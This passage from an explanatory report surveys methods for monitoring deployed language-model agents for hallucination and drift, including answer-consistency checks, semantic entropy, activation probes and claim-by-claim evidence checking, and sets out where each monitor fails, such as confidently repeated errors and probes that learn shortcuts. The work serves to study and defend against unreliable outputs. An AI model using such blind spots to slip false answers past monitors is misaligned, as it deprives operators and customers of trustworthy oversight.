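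Fernandez tested the method in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, but replaced the language model with a program that chose tools according to preset probabilities. Over 200 steps, the share of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15%. Across six runs, the method raised the alarm 126 steps after the shift began, give or take 8. By then, the share of safe tools had halved to about 37%. A set of fixed rules never triggered, because Fernandez had designed the shift so that no action would break them. The experiment shows that such a shift is possible but doesn't measure how often real agents drift without breaking a rule.

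Slower changes took longer to detect. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the alarm came between 286 and 752 steps after the shift began. Fernandez doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and the alarm threshold may leave little margin. In one simulation, a stretch from before the shift scored 0.15 and one from the end scored 0.22, with the threshold at 0.20.

The method also needs the agent to work correctly for its first 50 steps. Şenol's agents were failing well before turn 50, so the method would have recorded their failures as normal behaviour. Even with a record of correct behaviour, it would miss the decline in an agent that keeps calling the same tools while miscounting a passenger's vouchers.

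## Can disagreement between repeated answers expose a false one?

A model tends to give the same answer each time if it has learned the relevant fact, and different answers if it hasn't. For example, if the airline's agent hasn't learned the cancellation deadline, it may answer 24 hours, then 48, then 72. A monitor can therefore send the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This method makes use of the random variation that complicates drift tests. It requires only black-box access and no answer key.

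In Şenol's dialogues, repeated answers stayed fairly consistent while accuracy collapsed, which is one reason to be cautious about comparing answers to detect false ones. The method has a better record on single questions and short texts, which researchers developed it for.

### SelfCheckGPT

An early version for general text came from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*. Its most accurate variant works as follows:

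1. Generate the reply that the user will see, at temperature zero.
2. Generate 20 more replies to the same request, at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first reply, ask a language model whether each of the 20 others supports it. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5.
4. Average the 20 scores. A sentence near 1 is probably invented.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly false. In detecting those sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 93 out of 100 for area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88.

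Those scores look high partly because false sentences were so common that random guessing would have scored 73. SelfCheckGPT scored 53 on a harder test, which was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented. Random guessing would have scored 30.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a monitor that compares wording will raise false alarms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

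1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Another language model judges this, taking the question into account.
3. Estimate the probability pₖ of each cluster k. With grey-box access, this comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the cluster. With black-box access, it is simply the cluster's share of the ten answers.
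4. Compute the entropy over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the airline's agent answers "24 hours" five times, "48 hours" three times and "72 hours" twice. The cluster probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

semantic entropy = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

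Now suppose the agent answers "48 hours" all ten times. There is one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is zero. It would be zero whether the deadline really is 48 hours or is 24 hours and the agent has learned the wrong one, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Semantic entropy therefore can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time someone asks.

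Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a misconception, but their tests counted wrong answers of every kind. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are all several generations old.

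The clustering step can also cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer. An airline agent that sometimes outputs "a refund" and sometimes "a refund within seven days" could trigger a similar false alarm.

### The Detectability Gap study

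An average over all errors doesn't show how well a detector catches each kind, so *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) separated repeated errors from varying ones. The study tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, LLaDA and Dream). Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three factual question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA), and answered every question three times. A question counted as a hallucination if none of the three replies contained the right answer. The error counted as repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched, and as varying if all three differed.

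Disagreement between the answers separated varying errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Repeated errors made up 16% to 30% of hallucinations for Dream. For the other three models, they were the majority on every question set, reaching as high as 77%.

This comparison is partly circular because Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors by nearly the same quantity that they then used to detect them. With three answers, an error counts as varying only if all three differ, which also produces the highest possible disagreement score. The detector was therefore bound to do well on the varying errors and badly on the other group. The researchers acknowledge this and report a correlation of 0.94 to 1.00 in magnitude between the sorting measure and the detection score. They treat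 the large gap in performance as a description of how such detectors behave, not as independent evidence.

For a fairer test, they kept the same two groups but scored the replies in two other ways. One measure was how few words the full replies shared. The other used an embedding model to measure how far apart they were in meaning.

| What the detector compares | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors | Gap |
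|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers taken from the replies | 0.80–0.96 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Words of the full replies | 0.69–0.88 | 0.46–0.75 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Meaning of the full replies | 0.63–0.89 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.08–0.26 |

The gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

Even these measures aren't fully independent of the grouping, because both use the same three replies. If three replies name three different composers, they will also share fewer words. Darshan and colleagues therefore collected 18 replies per question from LLaDA, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The gap remained on TriviaQA (about 0.3) and HotpotQA (about 0.1) but nearly disappeared on PopQA. This check used only 50 questions from each set, so it supports the main finding but leaves the size of the gap uncertain.

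Another detector used only one reply at a time. It was tested on LLaDA and Dream, which are diffusion models that fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. It used how early and how confidently the answer settled, and had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. It did better on varying errors in all six tests, though two of the differences could be due to chance. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but not impossible, and other signals inside a model may help with them.

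The range of 16% to 77% is less reliable than the gap. When Darshan and colleagues counted two answers as matching only if each entailed the other, the share of repeated errors fell in every case, and the range became 7% to 56%. The study also counted some admissions of doubt as errors. Llama 3.1, for instance, replied three times that it couldn't determine the religion of St George's Cathedral, which the study counted as a repeated hallucination. LLaDA and Dream rarely gave such replies.

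### Why one AUROC can mislead

If r is the share of hallucinations that are repeated errors, then

overall AUROC = r × AUROC on repeated errors + (1 − r) × AUROC on varying errors

On TriviaQA, 77% of LLaDA's hallucinations were repeated errors. The detector's AUROC was 0.51 on these and 0.96 on varying errors, so its overall AUROC was 0.61. For Dream, its AUROC was 0.51 on repeated errors and 0.88 on varying ones, but only 30% of the errors were repeated, so its overall AUROC was 0.77. The detector scored much higher overall on Dream even though it did slightly worse on varying errors and no better on repeated ones.

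The same question can lead one model to repeat a wrong answer and another to give varying ones. Asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Both models got 347 questions wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied, and the reverse happened on 17. An operator therefore can't assume that a published AUROC will hold for a different model. If a provider replaces the model behind an API, a detector that relies on disagreement may start to miss more errors even if the new model is equally accurate.

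### Are repeated errors becoming more common?

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions differ so much, so trends within a single study are more informative. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. Requiring all ten samples to be identical is a far stricter standard than requiring two matching answers out of three.

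Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as repeated only if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's temperature-zero answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

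Training can also reduce disagreement between answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each question from two versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers had the same meaning, whether true or false, on 1.0% of questions for the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and on 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. Such training doesn't always reduce disagreement this much, since the share was 5.5% for an instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for another model, Tulu 3. In Liu's main test, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the share of questions with a single meaning from 40% to 38%.

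Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers less common but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, taking eight answers per question on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Repeated errors therefore probably became rarer overall but made up more of the remaining errors. Agreement between answers became a slightly worse guide to correctness. On the benchmarks that Althoubi hadn't used for fitting, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89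 to 0.83 for the larger one.

Larger commercial models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition maths. GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but agreed with itself less often. In a small follow-up with 48 questions and ten answers to each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement.

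These error rates probably overstate the problem for an airline. The questions were chosen to be very hard, some had doubtful answer keys, and each had only four options, so wrong answers could easily match by chance. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority choice stayed the same on only 56% of questions. This suggests that a monitor could expose some repeated errors by varying the wording or layout of the question as well as drawing new samples. Farquhar and colleagues also propose rephrasing as an extension of their method.

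Errors are rarer on easier questions but can still repeat. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from past US law-school admission tests, asking each question five times. It reports that when a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. However, Gemini's first answer was wrong on about 25 questions, and a majority vote over the five samples corrected 14 of them, so more than half of those errors did not repeat every time.

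Mistakes seem to be getting rarer, but a growing share of them are repeated errors. It is less clear whether the number of repeated errors is rising. Tan and colleagues found it level or slightly higher in larger models, while Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning reduces it. The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, and 48 questions are too few to establish a trend.

### Long answers and agents

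Because most replies contain more than one claim, Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. A claim gets a high score if the new answers disagree with it or with each other.

False claims in long answers tend to come in runs, and the later ones are harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and these follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. Once the text contains an invented fact, the model has something definite to continue from, so an agent that has invented a bereavement fare might describe its conditions quite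 consistently.

An agent can also be consistently wrong in what it does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents built on GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama several times on each task. In 52 of 144 hard cases, the agent used at most two different sequences of actions and was still wrong most of the time. The study classed tasks as hard when agents usually failed them, which made many failures inevitable. With more lenient grading, consistent agents were again right more often than inconsistent ones, even on hard tasks.

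Repeating an agent's actions may not be safe, because ten attempts at a refund could produce ten refunds. The airline can instead save the tool results and regenerate only the final reply. But if the document search returned a withdrawn refund policy, all ten replies will rely on it and probably agree.

### The cost of asking again

Semantic entropy with ten samples needs ten extra generations for every answer it checks. Liu estimates that such methods take five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Clustering the answers takes further computation. If each new answer is compared in both directions with one member of every existing cluster, ten answers need 18 entailment judgements when they all agree and 90 when they all differ. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate variant needs about 160 judgements for an eight-sentence passage, and Manakul and colleagues themselves call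 it computationally heavy.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer samples. With 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. A monitor can also stop sampling once the answers agree. In Ding's simulation, this used 60% fewer samples without making the majority answer less accurate. But when a model repeats the same error, its answers agree from the start, so the monitor stops early without detecting the error.

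Operators can also reduce the computation needed to compare the answers. Replacing SelfCheckGPT's language-model judge with a small model trained to recognise contradictions lowered its main score only from 93.4 to 92.5. An operator with white-box access can skip the entailment model and compare the activations behind the ten answers, though this still requires generating all ten. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, found that this worked about as well as semantic entropy on three older models.

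A semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer, so it needs white-box access but no extra answers. It is somewhat less accurate than semantic entropy itself. For Llama 3.2 3B, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.72 for the probe and 0.88 for semantic entropy on trivia questions. On two sets of biomedical and medical questions, the differences were 0.04 and 0.06. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats in every answer, because semantic entropy is zero for them.

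A second model can sometimes expose an error that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. In Ding's results, however, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the shared science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. Multiple-choice questions make such matches more likely, but models may also have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. If the airline's second model contradicts the first, someone should check the answer, but both models can also give the same false answer.

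## Can internal activations expose a confident error?

If a model gives the same false answer every time, comparing its answers can't expose the error. But the activations behind a false answer may still differ from those behind a true one, and a small classifier called a probe may be able to detect the difference. Monitors can also use activations to track traits such as power-seeking across model versions, but a hallucination probe scores individual answers.

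### How to build a probe

An operator with white-box access could build one for the airline's agent as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand of the agent's answers to questions with known answers.
2. Label each answer true or false.
3. Record the model's activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, this is a list of 8,192 numbers.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
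5. Choose the layer and the alarm threshold using answers that the classifier hasn't seen, and measure its accuracy on a further set.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is false. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, which can learn more complicated patterns.

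Most of the effort in using a probe goes into labelling the answers it is trained on. The probe adds little computation at run time, because the model already computes the activations when it writes the answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured about a tenth of a second per prompt for one linear probe, whereas SelfCheckGPT needed ten extra generations.

An airline that uses a closed model can't see its activations, but it could run each finished answer through a small open-weight model and probe that model's activations instead. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven models this way. The largest had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest, but their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 percentage points. The open-weight model's activations depend on its own training, though, and don't show how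 the original model arrived at its answer.

### Errors at 95% probability

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied false answers to which the model gave a very high probability. They asked five pairs of open-weight models 22,267 short factual questions. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities,

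confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

and counted an answer as confident if this was at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers each, and the instruction-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

The size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, it was 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another. The chat format also contributed. When Huang and colleagues removed it, three instruction-trained models made 47% to 83% fewer confident errors, though still 4 to 14 times as many as their base models. In the Tülu 3 family, whose developers published the intermediate versions, confident errors rose at every stage of training, from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

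When Huang and colleagues sampled again at temperature 0.7, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B gave the same false answer about 70% of the time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-trained ones.

They then tested whether other signals could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers for each of these two models.

| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
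|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (agreement among ten answers) | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Confidence | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across its whole vocabulary when it picks a token. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but applies it to tokens instead of meanings.

Suppose the airline's agent starts two answers with a token that has a probability of 96%. In the first, a single alternative has the other 4%, and the entropy is 0.17 nats. In the second, 40 alternatives share the 4% equally, and the entropy is 0.32 nats. In either case, ten samples at temperature 1 would all start with the top token about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰), so sampling would often show no difference between the answers. Entropy directly reflects how the remaining 4% is spread, and wrong answers tend to have more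 of this spread.

However, it adds little to plain confidence, as the table shows. It also doesn't need activations, since a full list of token probabilities would be enough, but commercial APIs return at most a few of these.

These AUROCs are too low for a useful alarm. An entropy threshold that catches 95% of the confident errors would also flag 85% of Mistral's correct answers and 76% of Qwen's. A less sensitive threshold misses most errors. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. These figures imply that the discarded answers included only 30% of Mistral's errors and 37% of Qwen's, and that more than half of the discarded answers were correct. When Huang and colleagues required a threshold to keep at least 97% of correct answers, it caught 5% to 8% of confident errors across four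 models.

Huang and colleagues got better results by training linear probes on 2,000 correct and 2,000 false answers, all confident, from each of three versions of Mistral-7B. The probes' AUROC was already 0.75 to 0.78 halfway through the network, where converting the activations into word predictions had given no early warning, and 0.80 to 0.82 near the last layer. Activations therefore seem to contain information about errors that the output probabilities lack, although the probes and the other signals weren't tested on the same answers.

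The study also proposes limiting how far preference training can push the preferred answer above the rejected one, to prevent confident errors. After eight passes through the training data, this limit produced 35% fewer confident errors than standard training, but only 2% fewer after one pass.

### Invented details in long answers

A reviewer can't tell from a single score which part of a long reply is false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because each has a clear start and end.

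Models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to label each entity as supported or not. The probe scored each token using activations near the end of the network. An entity's score was the highest among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also fine-tunes the model itself with LoRA. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on general questions (LongFact) and on medical questions that weren't in the training data (HealthBench).

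| Detector | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUROC | HealthBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Recall here is measured at a false-alarm rate of 10% per entity, which is high for long replies. If a correct reply from the airline's agent contained 20 names, dates and amounts, and false alarms were independent, the probe would flag at least one of them 88% of the time.

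The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On text with planted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The process counted an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so the probes may have partly learned to flag obscure facts.

The LoRA version can change what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes mostly prevented this in Llama 3.1 8B and left the AUROC at 0.89. Errors that involve only real entities are harder to detect. For example, the agent might attach a real 24-hour deadline to the wrong fare without inventing any detail. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method not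 yet reliable enough for production.

A 2026 successor, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues), used probes to correct errors as well as flag them. One probe found factual claims in the output of Gemma 3 12B, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it, and further probes scored its attempts during training. The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors, 13 from fixing flagged claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the reply while the model was still writing it. This fits Chakrabarti's finding that one false claim tends to lead to others. Scoring a correction with probes was also about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini 2.5 Pro check it.

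### Shortcuts in the test data

A probe learns whatever separates true from false answers in its training data, which may have little to do with truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six widely used test sets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself.

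Some test sets are also too easy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". A probe that separates such pairs may still miss a plausible but wrong refund deadline.

Mixing several tasks can inflate a detector's score too. The RAGTruth test set contains answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts written from data, but in only about half of the rest. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that flagging every text written from data gave an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.70 to 0.75 of published detectors. A linear probe scored 0.80 on the whole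 set but between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. When they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar failure. Two types of probe averaged 0.88 across twelve models on HaluBench, where models answer questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, the same types scored 0.46 and 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B, even though they had been trained on that dataset. The HaluBench result may also be partly due to wording, because the word-overlap measure scored 0.77 there. In a separate test, a probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

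### Familiar but false

Some probes may detect whether the model is drawing on something it learned, rather than whether the answer is true. For example, a model may learn a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. It can use that association to answer correctly that he taught law there, or wrongly that he was born there.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors that relied on an association with the prompt's subject from errors that didn't. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer relied on such an association. For Llama 3 8B, detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that didn't rely on one and 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that did.

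Errors based on an association made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects. An airline's customers mostly ask about common topics, so they may see these errors often. If the model's training text frequently mentions 24 hours alongside flight cancellations, its activations may look similar whether or not the airline's deadline is 24 hours.

This may also help explain why Huang and colleagues' probes did fairly well on confident errors. Those errors were disproportionately about obscure subjects, so the probes could have been partly detecting obscurity.

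### Is there a general signal?

Some results are hard to explain by shortcuts alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes from Marks and Tegmark (2023). Probes trained on statements comparing numbers reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier given only the wording reached 49%. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

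Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and topic-specific signals of truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of statement, such as definitions or logical inferences, worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on each of them. So when a probe fails on a new kind of data, that doesn't prove that no general signal exists, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports this. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other sets, and training on three sets together raised it by 23 to 42 percentage points for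 three models.

These experiments mostly used prepared statements, or cases where the model had given a different answer before the user pressed it. A model that hallucinates may never have learned the right answer, so its own mistakes are a better test. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used such mistakes from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word correctly judged the answer. Each word followed equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so neither the word nor the answer's length alone could predict the label.

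The probes were trained only on trivia questions. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, without its accompanying passages, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. However, the method doesn't rule out every shortcut. If correct answers tend to be short, a neural-network probe could learn to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. The better results came from neural-network probes, so this shortcut could account for part of the improvement.

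Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better, perhaps because their training data was more varied. Although the training labels covered only entities and trivia answers, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86 on maths problems. On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short ones, but on long answers, probes trained on short ones were about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. Applying a LoRA probe on one model to text written by another usually lowered its AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

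Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because the same activation values can represent different things in each model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on trivia questions, changing both the model and the question set. The average AUROC was 0.83, or 0.86 after calibration, compared with 0.87 when only the question set changed. Transfers involving TruthfulQA were the weakest. An operator that upgrades its model may be able to reuse some of its labelled data, but it still needs to retest the probe.

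The evidence suggests that a general signal of truth exists in the activations but is often weak, and that probes detect it more reliably when trained on varied data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that such signals degraded after small changes in how statements were presented. The airline should therefore train a probe on the full range of questions its customers ask, in their own wording, and test it on topics left out of training.

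It should also include questions whose true answer differs from the familiar one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that only cases where the possible explanations predict different results can show what a probe measures. For example, if most airlines allow 24 hours to cancel and this one allows 48, a probe that accepts "24 hours" and flags "48 hours" is probably detecting familiarity.

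## Can checking claims against evidence catch what the other methods miss?

A model that has learned the wrong cancellation deadline may repeat it with high confidence, and its activations may look much like those for a correct answer. Comparing the reply with the airline's policy can still reveal the error. If the policy allows 24 hours and the agent writes 48, the two texts conflict regardless of the model's confidence. The comparison requires only black-box access to the model and a document to check the reply against.

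An agent's claims still need checking against the source document even when the agent was given that document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara. On it, the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries of a supplied text. Those rates come from an automatic checker, so they include its mistakes.

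### Checking a reply claim by claim

A full check has five steps:

1. Decide whether the reply needs checking. A greeting doesn't.
2. Split the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
3. Find evidence. Often the agent already has it, because it searched documents or called a tool before answering.
4. Test whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Flag the unsupported words, then warn the customer, block the reply or send it to a reviewer.

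Suppose the airline's policy is: "Saver fares are fully refundable within 24 hours of booking, except those bought at an airport desk. Refunds reach the original card within seven working days." The agent tells a customer: "You can cancel your Saver fare within 48 hours for a full refund. The money will reach your card within seven working days, or you can take a voucher worth 10% more."

| Claim | Evidence in the policy | Verdict |
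|---|---|---|
| Full refund within 48 hours | 24 hours | Contradicted |
| Refund goes to the card | Original card | Supported |
| Refund takes up to seven working days | Seven working days | Supported |
| Voucher worth 10% more | None | Unsupported |

The deadline is wrong. The voucher may be invented, or it may come from a promotion that the search didn't find. The reply also doesn't tell the customer about the airport-desk exception, and the table doesn't show this omission because it only covers claims that the reply makes.

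### Entailment classifiers, token-level checkers and judges

An entailment classifier is a small model that takes the evidence and a claim as input. It estimates the probabilities that the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, which correspond to the three verdicts in the table. Groundedness checkers such as MiniCheck do a similar job but usually give only two verdicts, supported and unsupported.

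*MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent framework for research groups that runs a small version of MiniCheck locally, so no query leaves the site. On 120 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth, the checker's AUROC was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks. Operators should therefore test a checker on the kind of text their agent writes.

A token-level checker skips the splitting step. It reads the evidence, question and reply together and labels every token of the reply. *LettuceDetect* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a compact model, to do this on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The detector merges neighbouring tokens with a hallucination probability above 0.5 into a single span. In the airline's reply, it should ideally highlight "48 hours" and the voucher.

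An LLM judge receives the same material in a prompt and returns a verdict. Judges are slower and cost more, although several companies now sell decision models, which assign a probability to each verdict on a fixed list instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) compared five of them with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Checking a response against its source took gpt-6-sol about 2 seconds. Perplexity's decision model took a third of a second and cost less than 1% as much.

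A model's activations can be better than its stated verdict for detecting claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an "observer" model read the evidence, question and response, and trained a linear classifier on the observer's activations. Asking the observer for a verdict instead lowered the AUROC by at least 0.166 for all four models they tried. The observer reads only text, so the classifier works even when a closed model wrote the response.

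### HaluGate, a design for live traffic

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a December 2025 post from an open-source project for serving language models, describes a system called HaluGate that checks replies before users see them. It treats the results of the agent's tool calls as the evidence. In the post's example, a tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres high, and the model replies that it dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall.

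HaluGate uses three small models. The first, a classifier, decides whether the user's question calls for facts. This takes about 12 milliseconds (ms), and the classifier was right 96.4% of the time on validation data. HaluGate skips the check for queries that aren't factual, such as requests for poems or help with code. These make up about 35% of production queries, though a later paper, *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), puts the share at 40% to 60%. The post also reports a 72.2% efficiency gain from skipping these queries, but doesn't explain how leaving out 35% of queries could save that much.

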